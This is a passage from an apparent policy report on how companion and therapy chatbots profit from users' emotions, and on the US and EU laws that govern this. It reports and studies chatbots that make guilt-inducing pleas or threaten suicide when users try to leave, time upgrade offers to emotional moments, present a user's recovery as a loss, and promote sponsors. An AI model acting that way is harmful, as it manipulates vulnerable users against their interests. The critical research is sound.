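A companion character can make another appeal when a user cancels. When the researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's made a slight attempt to induce guilt, then described itself walking away. These were single replies, so another attempt might have produced a different response.

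Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the company against the user's interests. The total includes pop-up ads that some would call ordinary marketing, so the examples are more informative than the count. The researchers used each app only briefly, so they couldn't observe how it treats someone who has been attached to it for months. They also didn't measure whether these designs lead people to pay.

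### Upgrade offers during emotional exchanges

Users have described paying at emotional moments. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. Her app limited her free messages each day, and she said that "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast", after which she had to pay for more.

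In her case, reaching the message limit during a quarrel was enough to make her pay, without any special offer. The company need not have designed the chatbot to start quarrels, since a model trained on romantic fiction might do so anyway. But the company would still profit from them and would have less reason to fix the behavior.

Another participant thought his companion was worth $40 because it helped with his mental health. He also said he wanted to leave the app, Kindroid, but could not stay away because the characters seemed so lifelike. Both can be true, so it is hard to tell from a payment alone whether a user is satisfied or stuck.

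Replika's reviews contain similar complaints. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) identified 800 complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot among 154,315 Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023. It classified 93 of the complaints as describing a "seductive marketing scheme", in which the app used misleading marketing to entice users inappropriately. Those 93 are a tiny share of all reviews, but that share is a poor measure of how often users received such messages, because reviewers choose what to write about, and someone who welcomed a suggestive message and bought the upgrade had no reason to complain.

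### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. They made the most direct allegation so far that a companion app times its sales offers to users' feelings. According to Chow, they alleged that Replika bots send users a blurred "romantic" image that opens a prompt to buy the premium version when clicked. The bots also allegedly bring up premium upgrades during especially emotional or sexual parts of a conversation.

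The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) also accuses Luka of aiming Replika ads at vulnerable people, promising therapeutic benefits without clinical validation, misstating research and inventing testimonials. Some testimonials allegedly displayed real people's social media handles. Encode says Replika promises users an "always-available, professional girlfriend and therapist". If these allegations are true, the ads would tend to attract the people most likely to become attached.

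The groups' examples can't establish how many users received such offers or bought anything because of them. Replika did not respond to TIME's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier responded to other criticism of the chatbot by saying that no company can account for everything people say in a chat. That is a reasonable defense of an odd reply but a weak defense of a prompt to buy premium, which the company must have built itself.

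As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) still listed it as a complaint in August. The FTC opened a wider inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 (Meador, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*). Italy has fined Replika's operator €5 million, but over data protection rather than sales tactics.

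US authorities have challenged a similar tactic in another kind of app. After a referral from the FTC, the Justice Department accused the operator of Sendit of using fake messages to trick children and teenagers into buying premium subscriptions. A Replika user, by contrast, knows that a program sent the blurred picture but may want to see it anyway, so the objection in her case is more about pressure than deception.

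### What happens when users say goodbye

Companies have a commercial reason to intervene when a user is leaving, and chatbot users often signal this by saying goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined conversations with three chatbots and found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, and in more than half of the longest ones. Most people close a shopping or news app without saying anything, so the company has no chance to reply.

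The researchers then tested six companion apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply fit one of six categories of manipulation, and they agreed on nearly all the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
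| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Including Flourish, a wellness app that sold no premium features at the time, would lower it to about 31%.

The rate also depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without meaning harm. Replies that implied the user was hurting the chatbot by leaving, or that tried to restrain the user, are harder to excuse, and made up at most 13% of the five apps' replies.

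Some of the worst companion behavior may come from characters that users create. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to leave a companion on Character.AI, it threatened suicide. Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book. The operator decides whether to allow such threats, even if it didn't write them.

### More time, but no evidence of more sales

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column of the table shows their answers on a 100-point scale.

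| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

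All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times as much engagement refers to messages, and it makes the effect sound larger than it is because participants sent only about one message for every four people after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply kept participants chatting about 80 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger led people to send more messages and words after the manipulative replies, but not to stay longer, which suggests that they objected quickly and left. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were going, and many were polite about it. One participant suggested talking again "maybe after 8:00 pm" after the chatbot described grabbing them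 by the arm.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation because Jessie's neutral reply closed the conversation, while the manipulative ones invited a response. A harmless question, such as where the user was going, might also have kept people chatting for another minute. The researchers would have needed to test such a question to separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary conversation.

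The experiments also provide little evidence about attachment, because participants had only just met Jessie. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes as after 15. A person who has confided in a companion for a year might feel much guiltier about leaving, or might have learned to ignore its pleas.

The experiments found that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increase time spent in the app, but none measured whether they increase sales. Extra time is valuable to an app that shows ads or limits free messages. An app that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for every extra reply, so it benefits only if the user becomes more likely to subscribe or renew. The harsher replies could make that less likely, because they made people more inclined to quit. The "one more thing" reply didn't make people more inclined to quit, so it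 is the most tempting for a company to keep.

### Relief from loneliness

Companion apps also help people. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarizes earlier research led by De Freitas, which found that AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did, largely because users felt heard. For someone with nobody to call at night, that is a substantial benefit and may be worth a monthly fee.

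Part of the evidence that talking to a companion chatbot can bring relief came from 314 people who did so for 15 minutes a day over one week. The researchers supplied the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and limited the sessions. The result is good evidence of relief, but it can't show what happens after a year with an app that sells upgrades and sends users pleas to stay.

Critics doubt that companions relieve loneliness for long. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes one argument that companions reproduce loneliness in a new form instead of sustainably reducing it, and another that they exploit it by maximizing engagement. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomized trial in which companion use took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. A companion could make a user feel less lonely tonight and still make them less likely to call a friend tomorrow.

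### Are subscriptions better than ads?

Subscriptions have an advantage over ads because the company needs users to think the service is worth paying for, while advertisers pay for users' attention whether or not users are glad to give it. Economic models of general-purpose chatbots support part of this argument. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, ads reduce the value users get from the service, and in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), answers without ads build engagement while answers with ads reduce it.

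A company that sells upgrades has to limit the free version enough that people will pay. A search tool might give free users slower answers. A companion app might save memories of past conversations only for subscribers, so a user who told it about her brother's death would have to subscribe for it to use what she said in later chats.

The goodbye study is only weak evidence for preferring subscriptions to advertising. The three commercial apps that carried ads gave manipulative replies 43% of the time, compared with 29% for the two that didn't. But Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. With so few apps, the difference could easily be due to something else, such as the characters users had created.

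### When recovery would end the subscription

The harder test for subscriptions is a user who gets better. Suppose Maya pays $10 a month because she is lonely, and would cancel if she no longer needed the company. If the chance of canceling stays the same every month, the average revenue from a subscriber is:

monthly price ÷ monthly chance of canceling

Imagine two apps. The first makes lonely evenings easier without changing much else, and 5% of its subscribers cancel each month. The second helps people rebuild friendships, so 12.5% cancel. These rates are invented, but they show the conflict:

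First app: $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200
Second app: $10 ÷ 0.125 = $80

The second app does more for its users but earns less from each, so it would need two and a half times as many subscribers to match the first app's revenue. It could attract them if people who recover recommend it to others, but embarrassment about having used a companion app may keep them quiet. The company would also be losing subscribers while it waited for its reputation to grow.

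A subscription app would lose customers if it didn't help at all, but also if users stopped needing it. The company therefore has a financial reason to make users feel better each evening, but not to make them need the app less. Human therapists who charge by the session face a similar conflict, although professional duties and agreed treatment goals restrain them.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete Replika after an exam because she felt she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When another participant mentioned that he was tired of studying, his ChatGPT-based companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once "life starts getting better". Both chatbots presented the user's recovery as a loss, whereas a good therapist would welcome it. Neither case shows that a company planned to hold back a user's recovery.

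The conflict doesn't apply to everyone. A housebound widower may want company for the rest of his life, and an app that provides it at a fair price serves him well for as long as he pays. Companies can't distinguish him from Maya by looking at renewals, because both keep renewing. They could learn more by regularly asking subscribers how lonely they are and how often they see other people, then checking whether those who improve are more likely to leave.

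## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

No single law in the United States or the European Union governs how companies make money from what people confide to chatbots. Whether a practice is legal depends on what the company does with the conversation, what it promised and where the user is. Utah has some of the most specific rules, in a 2025 law called HB 452. In most other states, users depend largely on general consumer-protection and privacy law, because HIPAA rarely applies to chatbots.

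### The FTC's powers

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices by almost any company, whether or not the company calls its product therapy. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

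Deception is usually easier for the FTC to prove than unfairness because the agency can compare a company's promises with its conduct. A chatbot company can therefore reduce its risk by promising less. The FTC could still charge it with unfairness, as it did BetterHelp, but would then have to show substantial injury. The harm of showing an ad to a grieving person is hard to measure.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, but it can seek fines if the company violates an order or a specific rule, such as the Health Breach Notification Rule. This rule covers apps and websites that keep personal health records but fall outside HIPAA. A "breach" includes a company's own unauthorized disclosures as well as theft by hackers. If a mood-tracking chatbot sent users' records to an advertising platform without their permission, the company would have to notify the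 users and the FTC. The agency first enforced the rule in 2023, against the prescription-discount service GoodRx, which it accused of sharing health information with advertising platforms.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule may not cover many chatbots. It applies to a health record only if the record can draw on more than one source, such as a user's messages and readings from a sleep tracker, so a chatbot that stores only its own chats may be exempt. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers health apps. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, joined a dissent arguing that the changes went beyond what Congress had authorized. He now chairs the agency, which may therefore be reluctant to apply the rule more broadly.

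### Which chatbots and companies HB 452 covers

HB 452 grew partly out of an agreement Utah's AI office had made covering a mental-health chatbot for students, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The agreement was part of a program that relaxes rules for companies while the state studies their products. The law took effect on May 7, 2025.

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental-health chatbot by two conditions. First, it must use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones people have with a licensed therapist. Second, either the company must present it as able to provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental-health condition, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. Calling a product a wellness app is therefore not enough to exempt it from the law.

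The definition excludes programs that only provide scripted output, although people may confide just as much in them. It also excludes programs that only analyze what people type to connect them with a human therapist. That would exempt a BetterHelp-style questionnaire, so Utah's law wouldn't cover the best-documented way a therapy service has shared data with advertisers.

HB 452 protects anyone who is in Utah when they use the chatbot. It covers a tourist in Salt Lake City but not a Utah resident visiting Denver.

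The duties fall on the "supplier", a term that HB 452 borrows from another part of the Utah Code. It means a seller, broker or other person who regularly solicits or engages in consumer transactions, "whether or not he deals directly with the consumer". According to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, if a sleep clinic puts another company's chatbot on its website, the definition mainly covers the clinic but may also include the company that made the chatbot.

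### Selling or sharing conversations

HB 452 bans suppliers from selling or sharing users' health information, and also anything users type to the chatbot. It makes three exceptions:

- A health-care provider may request health information with the user's consent.
- The supplier may give it to the user's health plan if the user asks.
- The supplier may share what the chatbot needs to work with a contractor, if both follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as though HIPAA applied to them.

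None of these exceptions allows a sale to an advertiser or data broker, even with the user's consent. Removing names doesn't make a sale legal, because the ban covers all user input and the law's definition of "individually identifiable health information" doesn't require that the information identify anyone. An arrangement like the one between Crisis Text Line and Loris would therefore probably be illegal for a mental-health chatbot in Utah. A company could still train its own models on users' conversations, because that doesn't involve a third party.

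Because of a drafting flaw, the exceptions apply only to health information, not to other user input. Read literally, they might let a company send the contractor that runs its language model a message about insomnia but not one about dinner. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and WSGR Data Advisor summarizes the exceptions as if they covered both. The law also defines "approved scientific research" but never uses the term in its rules, so a university that wanted to study the conversations has no exception to rely on.

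Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers far more companies because it applies to all kinds of health data rather than to one type of chatbot. A company needs a person's consent to collect or share more of this data than the requested service requires, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. To sell the data, the company needs a separate signed authorization that expires after a year. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data, including health data, even with consent.

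The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, has raised the question of what happens to users' conversations when a chatbot company fails. On November 23, 2026, 42 attorneys general objected to its plan to auction its platform along with chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. They objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could sell the data again. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the chats include discussions of suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters, and Character.AI linked the chats to users' profiles, IP addresses and, for users it had flagged, risk scores.

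Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats (Smalley 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). In a test by consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist made a stronger promise: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

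It isn't clear how far a court would hold a company to a confidentiality promise that its chatbot made up. Regulators have a reasonable argument under deception law, because deception depends on what users would believe rather than on whether the company meant to mislead them. A user who asks a chatbot about confidentiality and gets a clear answer has little reason to check the privacy policy for a different one.

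On December 2, the company announced the winning bid, more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said the chats will go to the new owner so that users can keep their accounts and chat histories. It also said no under-18 accounts will transfer, which meets one of the states' main objections. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but a binding condition of sale would protect users more than a stated commitment does.

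US bankruptcy law lets a judge approve a sale of personal data that conflicts with the seller's privacy policy, but only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) includes a statement from North Carolina's attorney general that the court handling that sale has ordered such a review. The judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

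State health-privacy laws differ in how they treat bankruptcy sales. Washington's act doesn't count a transfer of data in bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes control of the business and complies with the act. Utah's HB 452 has no such exception, so the state could argue that a bankruptcy sale of Character.AI can't include Utah users' conversations. It would first have to show that Character.AI's therapist characters make the service a mental-health chatbot under the law.

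### Targeting people by their emotional state

HB 452 comes closest to an outright ban on emotional-state targeting. Under the bill, a supplier can't use what someone types to a mental-health chatbot to decide whether to show an ad, to choose the product or to customize how the ad looks. This holds wherever the ad appears, so a supplier couldn't use a conversation about loneliness to choose an ad shown later on another app.

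The law bans ads that depend on anything a user types, whether or not the message is about mental health. A company therefore doesn't need software that can tell a message about grief from a request for recipes. Making that distinction is the weak point of the filters at OpenAI and Meta.

The ban applies only to "content provided to a mental health chatbot". The time someone opens the app isn't content in the ordinary sense, and neither is a visit to a sleep company's website or a place on an uploaded customer list. An operator could argue that the law lets it show sleep ads to anyone who opens the app at four in the morning.

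HB 452 also makes an exception for ads for the chatbot itself. A company can use a user's messages to decide when to offer its own premium plan, so it may time the offer to a moment of distress. The exception doesn't extend to the rule on customizing ads, so the company couldn't rewrite the offer to mention, for example, the death of the user's brother. For companion apps that count as mental-health chatbots, the exception leaves open much of what critics accuse Replika of doing.

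Washington's act is better suited to mood scores and proxies. Its definition of health data covers information that a company infers from unrelated data, including by machine learning. If a company concluded from someone's shopping and late-night searches that she was depressed, that conclusion would count as health data, and the company would need her consent to use it for ads. It is less clear whether a guess that she felt low on Tuesday evening would reveal her "mental health status" or only an ordinary mood.

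The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, and for advertising the realistic exception is the person's explicit consent. The EU's highest court has interpreted health data broadly, ruling in 2024 that it includes the details people enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online. A chatbot message about insomnia would probably count as health data too.

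The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses health data, even if the user consents. The ban clearly covers Instagram and Facebook, so Meta couldn't legally use a European's conversation about depression to choose an ad on either. A chatbot may fall outside the ban because the law defines a platform as a service that stores users' content and distributes it to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that definition well.

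The EU's AI Act prohibits some exploitation of vulnerable people, whatever data a system uses. The prohibition has applied since February 2025 and sets several conditions, all of which a regulator would have to prove:

- The system exploits a vulnerability that results from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior.
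- The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Each condition excludes many ads. Severe, long-lasting depression may count as a disability, but one evening of low mood would not. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, because anyone can experience it. A separate ban on manipulative techniques might cover a companion app that exploits loneliness, but it too requires significant harm.

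A sleep supplement that costs €20 and does nothing would almost certainly fall below the AI Act's threshold for harm. A system that found people in severe debt and steered them to ruinous loans would be a much stronger case, and the guidelines give a similar example. The Act therefore guards against the worst outcomes but has little bearing on everyday advertising to people who feel low.

### Ads and hidden sponsorship in a conversation

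HB 452 lets a supplier advertise a specific product in a therapy chat if the chatbot clearly labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. A supplier breaks this rule if it takes a fee and has the chatbot recommend an app as though the advice were the chatbot's own.

Outside Utah, the FTC could treat the same conduct as deceptive, because most people would want to know that someone had paid for a recommendation. The FTC has long applied this principle to paid endorsers, and its staff warned in 2023 that it extends to AI products that steer users toward a sponsor. This power covers ChatGPT and flight-booking assistants as well as therapy apps. But the FTC would first have to find out about the payment, and a transcript may not reveal it.

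Labels made little difference in the e-book experiment, so HB 452's ban on using messages to choose ads probably protects people in therapy more than its labeling requirement does.

The law's limits on advertising don't prohibit a chatbot from recommending that someone seek help from a licensed professional, "including a specific licensed professional". Without this clause, a company might worry that suggesting a therapist to someone in crisis would count as an ad. But the clause doesn't exclude paid referrals. A therapist could pay to be the one the chatbot names, and the operator could argue that it needn't label the recommendation. The FTC could still challenge a hidden payment as deceptive.

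Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy but have no rules in these laws about ads in the chatbots they still allow. The Illinois law, which a Kansas licensing board reproduces in *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (BSRB, 2025), forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also forbids licensed professionals to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, but it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Nevada forbids AI systems to provide mental-health care or claim that they can. These laws remove some products that might carry ads, but they also give companies a reason to call their products something other than therapy.

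### One message about insomnia

Suppose Maya, who is in Salt Lake City, tells a mental-health chatbot that she wakes at four every morning and can't get back to sleep. The chatbot replies sympathetically, suggests getting out of bed until she feels tired, and adds that many people find a supplement called RestWell helpful. The maker of RestWell, a fictional product, pays the chatbot's operator for every mention.

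The operator has broken HB 452 twice. The chatbot disclosed neither that this was an ad nor that someone had paid for it, and the operator's system used Maya's message to choose the product. Adding a label would fix only the first problem. The outcome changes if the operator does something else:

| What the operator does | Likely result under HB 452 |
|---|---|
| Labels the RestWell ad but still chooses it because of Maya's message | Illegal |
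| Shows every user the same labeled RestWell ad, whatever they type | Legal |
| Shows a labeled RestWell ad because Maya visited its website last week | Probably legal, since the visit isn't something she typed to the chatbot |
| Has the chatbot mention RestWell without any payment or business connection | Probably legal, since this is advice rather than advertising |
| Uses her message to decide when to offer its own premium plan | Legal if labeled, but it can't tailor the offer to what she wrote |
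| Recommends a named sleep doctor | Legal, and perhaps even if the doctor paid |
| Tells RestWell's maker that Maya has insomnia | Illegal |

If Maya were in Denver, HB 452 wouldn't apply. The FTC could still object to the hidden payment, but a clearly labeled supplement ad chosen based on her message would probably be legal under the FTC's rules, as long as the operator had never promised otherwise.

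### Whether HB 452 covers ChatGPT

The wording could plausibly include a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy, but the wording also covers any chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can "help a user manage" a mental-health condition. That standard is easy to meet, and many people already use ChatGPT this way. OpenAI has also publicized its work to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, which a regulator could cite as evidence that the belief is reasonable.

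OpenAI would have good arguments that Utah's law doesn't cover ChatGPT. Most conversations with ChatGPT are nothing like those with a therapist, and the legislature wrote the law for mental-health chatbots, not chatbots in general. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the FDA hasn't authorized any chatbot for mental-health care and that experts warn against using general-purpose ones for it. A company could cite such warnings to argue that a reasonable person wouldn't expect treatment, but someone can doubt that ChatGPT is a therapist and still think it helps them cope with anxiety.

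A court might hesitate to classify ChatGPT as a mental-health chatbot, because OpenAI then couldn't use any message from a user in Utah to choose an ad. Even OpenAI's own example, a meal-kit ad under a question about recipes, would be illegal there. A court might avoid this result by treating only some uses as covered, such as a version of ChatGPT that someone had set up to act as a therapist. But the law defines a type of technology rather than a type of conversation, so this reading would stretch the law's wording. No court appears to have considered the question.

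If HB 452 doesn't cover assistants like ChatGPT, its strict ad rules apply only to specialized apps, which fewer people use. People who discuss mental-health problems with ChatGPT would then depend on OpenAI's own policy.

### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum penalties vary widely:

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC | Usually no fine for a first violation |
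| Health Breach Notification Rule | FTC | Over $50,000 per violation |
| Utah's HB 452 | State consumer-protection division | $2,500 per violation |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Attorney general and individuals | $7,500 per violation, plus damages to people who sue |
| GDPR | National data-protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act | European Commission and national authorities | 6% of worldwide revenue |
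| AI Act's bans | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Utah's fine is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose an operator uses messages to choose one ad for each of 10,000 people in Utah. The maximum is $25 million if each ad is a separate violation, but $2,500 if the targeting system counts as a single violation. HB 452 doesn't specify which method applies. A court can also make the company give up money it earned illegally and pay it to the people harmed. The law doesn't expressly let users sue, so Maya would depend on the state to act.

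Companies can't use HB 452's affirmative defense to escape its advertising rules. An affirmative defense lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the text of the bill as passed, limits this one to accusations of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct. Some summaries, including *Chatbots in Check*, describe the defense without mentioning its limits. To use it, a company must file a written policy with the state and follow it. Among other things, the policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot and how the company puts users' mental health ahead of "engagement metrics or profit". It must also ensure compliance with the data and advertising rules, so a company that targets ads illegally could also lose its defense against those accusations.

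As of early December 2026, Utah doesn't appear to have announced any case under HB 452, and no authority appears to have fined a company under the AI Act for exploiting vulnerable people. HB 452 has been in force for only 19 months, so the lack of cases doesn't mean that companies comply. The first lawsuit under Washington's act, filed against Amazon in 2025, concerned location data from phone apps rather than chatbots. The GDPR has a longer enforcement record. According to Mills, a regulator fined Replika's operator under it, citing weak age checks.

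The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots could reveal more about how they earn money. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they "monetize user engagement", how they use or share personal information from conversations, and what they tell users about data collection. But the inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, and it relies on a power to study industries rather than to prosecute them. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings.

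In October 2026 the FTC also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, an agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The investigation is mainly about security incidents. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC also wants marketing materials and documents about the companies' privacy policies. These materials could show whether the companies' assurances match what they do with conversations, but there is no public sign that the FTC is investigating the ads in ChatGPT.

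### New state laws and federal bills

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Mills names California's SB 243, New York's companion-chatbot law and Connecticut's SB 5 as the main state limits on companion apps. The California and New York laws mostly require operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts. Neither law stops an app from offering an upgrade during an argument. California's law lets users sue, which Utah's doesn't expressly do. It isn't clear whether any other state has enacted a ban like Utah's on using a conversation to choose ads.

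Several members of Congress have proposed federal rules, but none of the following bills appears to have become law:

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do | Whom it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| A June bill on health and location data | Ban the sale of such data that people enter into AI systems | People who use AI systems |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Set safety and privacy rules for chatbot providers | Children |
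| Addictive Design Act | Ban chatbots with features that foster dependence | Minors |

The June proposal, described in Ofonagoro's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026), would close off the data-broker market. It might do little about ads in assistants, because OpenAI and Meta can profit from conversations without selling them. To cover such ads, a law would have to restrict how companies use the data themselves, as HB 452 does.

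The SAFE KIDS Act has sponsors from both parties and responds to concern about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The Addictive Design Act comes closest to addressing the sales tactics of companion apps. Its list of addictive features includes requiring payment to continue a conversation, as IANS reported in *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). It also includes avatars, typing bubbles and the use of personal information from earlier chats. The bill wouldn't have helped the young woman who ran out of free messages while arguing with her companion, unless she had been a minor at the time. It could also have an unwelcome side effect, since an app that can't charge teenagers to keep talking may show them ads instead.

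Companies can fairly complain that the growing number of state laws is hard to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a "complex and increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", and a small developer may struggle to work out whether its app is a mental-health chatbot in Utah, a companion in California or illegal therapy in Illinois. Vague terms such as "supplier" make compliance harder. The complaint is weaker against the advertising rules, because a company that never uses conversations to choose ads would comply with Utah's targeting rule everywhere, without checking where each user is or what the conversation is about. It would lose the revenue from those ads, but that is a separate objection from the difficulty of following many different state laws.

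## Safeguards for therapeutic chatbots and their costs

Existing law lets operators set their own policies for many emotional conversations with chatbots, so people in distress depend heavily on the safeguards that operators adopt or legislators add. Each proposed safeguard blocks some ways of making money from distress but leaves others open. Each also reduces the operator's revenue, removes a useful feature or restricts free access.

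### No ads at all

Qiu and Mei compared the published policies of six AI products in May 2026 and found that only those for Anthropic's assistant Claude explicitly promised no ads. According to Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, and advertisers won't influence Claude's answers or place unrequested products in them.

The announcement gives an example much like Maya's, in which a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic objects even to ads that are kept separate from the answer, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app when a short conversation might help them more.

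The promise rules out ads near the chat and sponsored recommendations. Anthropic still has an incentive to keep subscribers paying, and the promise doesn't mention products that other companies build on its models. In the flight-booking experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes promoted the sponsor when the site's instructions favored it.

Anthropic can also change its policy, and has promised only to explain its reasons if it revisits it. The company argues that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI relaxed its health rule two months after its first ads, which fits that prediction, but one company's first year is weak evidence.

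Anthropic funds Claude through enterprise contracts and subscriptions instead of ads, and acknowledges that giving up ad revenue has tradeoffs. Free users may also be worse off if ads would have paid for more messages or a better model.

### Ads chosen only from the current conversation

A less drastic rule would let operators choose ads based on the current conversation but not on memory, past chats or uploaded customer lists. For example, an operator couldn't use what a user said about her sleep last week to choose an ad shown under today's question about paint. Operators would lose some revenue because they would know less about who is likely to buy.

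Limiting ad targeting to the current conversation works much better for a general-purpose assistant than for a mental-health chatbot. An assistant can show ads beside recipes and use a sensitive-topic exclusion to keep them out of conversations about grief. In a mental-health chatbot, nearly every conversation is sensitive, so the exclusion would block almost all ads. Without the exclusion, ads would be targeted using the information that most needs protecting.

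Users may also hold back if they know an ad system reads what they type. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization. Survey answers don't always predict behavior, but a user who does hold back, for example by leaving out the reason for her insomnia, will get worse advice.

An operator could show every user the same ad, much as a clinic might put a sponsor's name on the wall. The ad would reveal nothing about the person who sees it, but advertisers would probably pay less for it.

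### Separating conversations from the ad system

Operators can build such limits into their systems. The chat server would store messages under a random number instead of a name or email address. The ad server would receive only what it needs to display an ad, such as the user's country and language, and no number that links back to the chat. A programmer who wanted to target ads by mood would then have to build a new connection between the two systems, which an auditor could look for. Kwesi and colleagues recommend safeguards at this level partly because many of their interviewees wanted more protection but felt unable to arrange it themselves.

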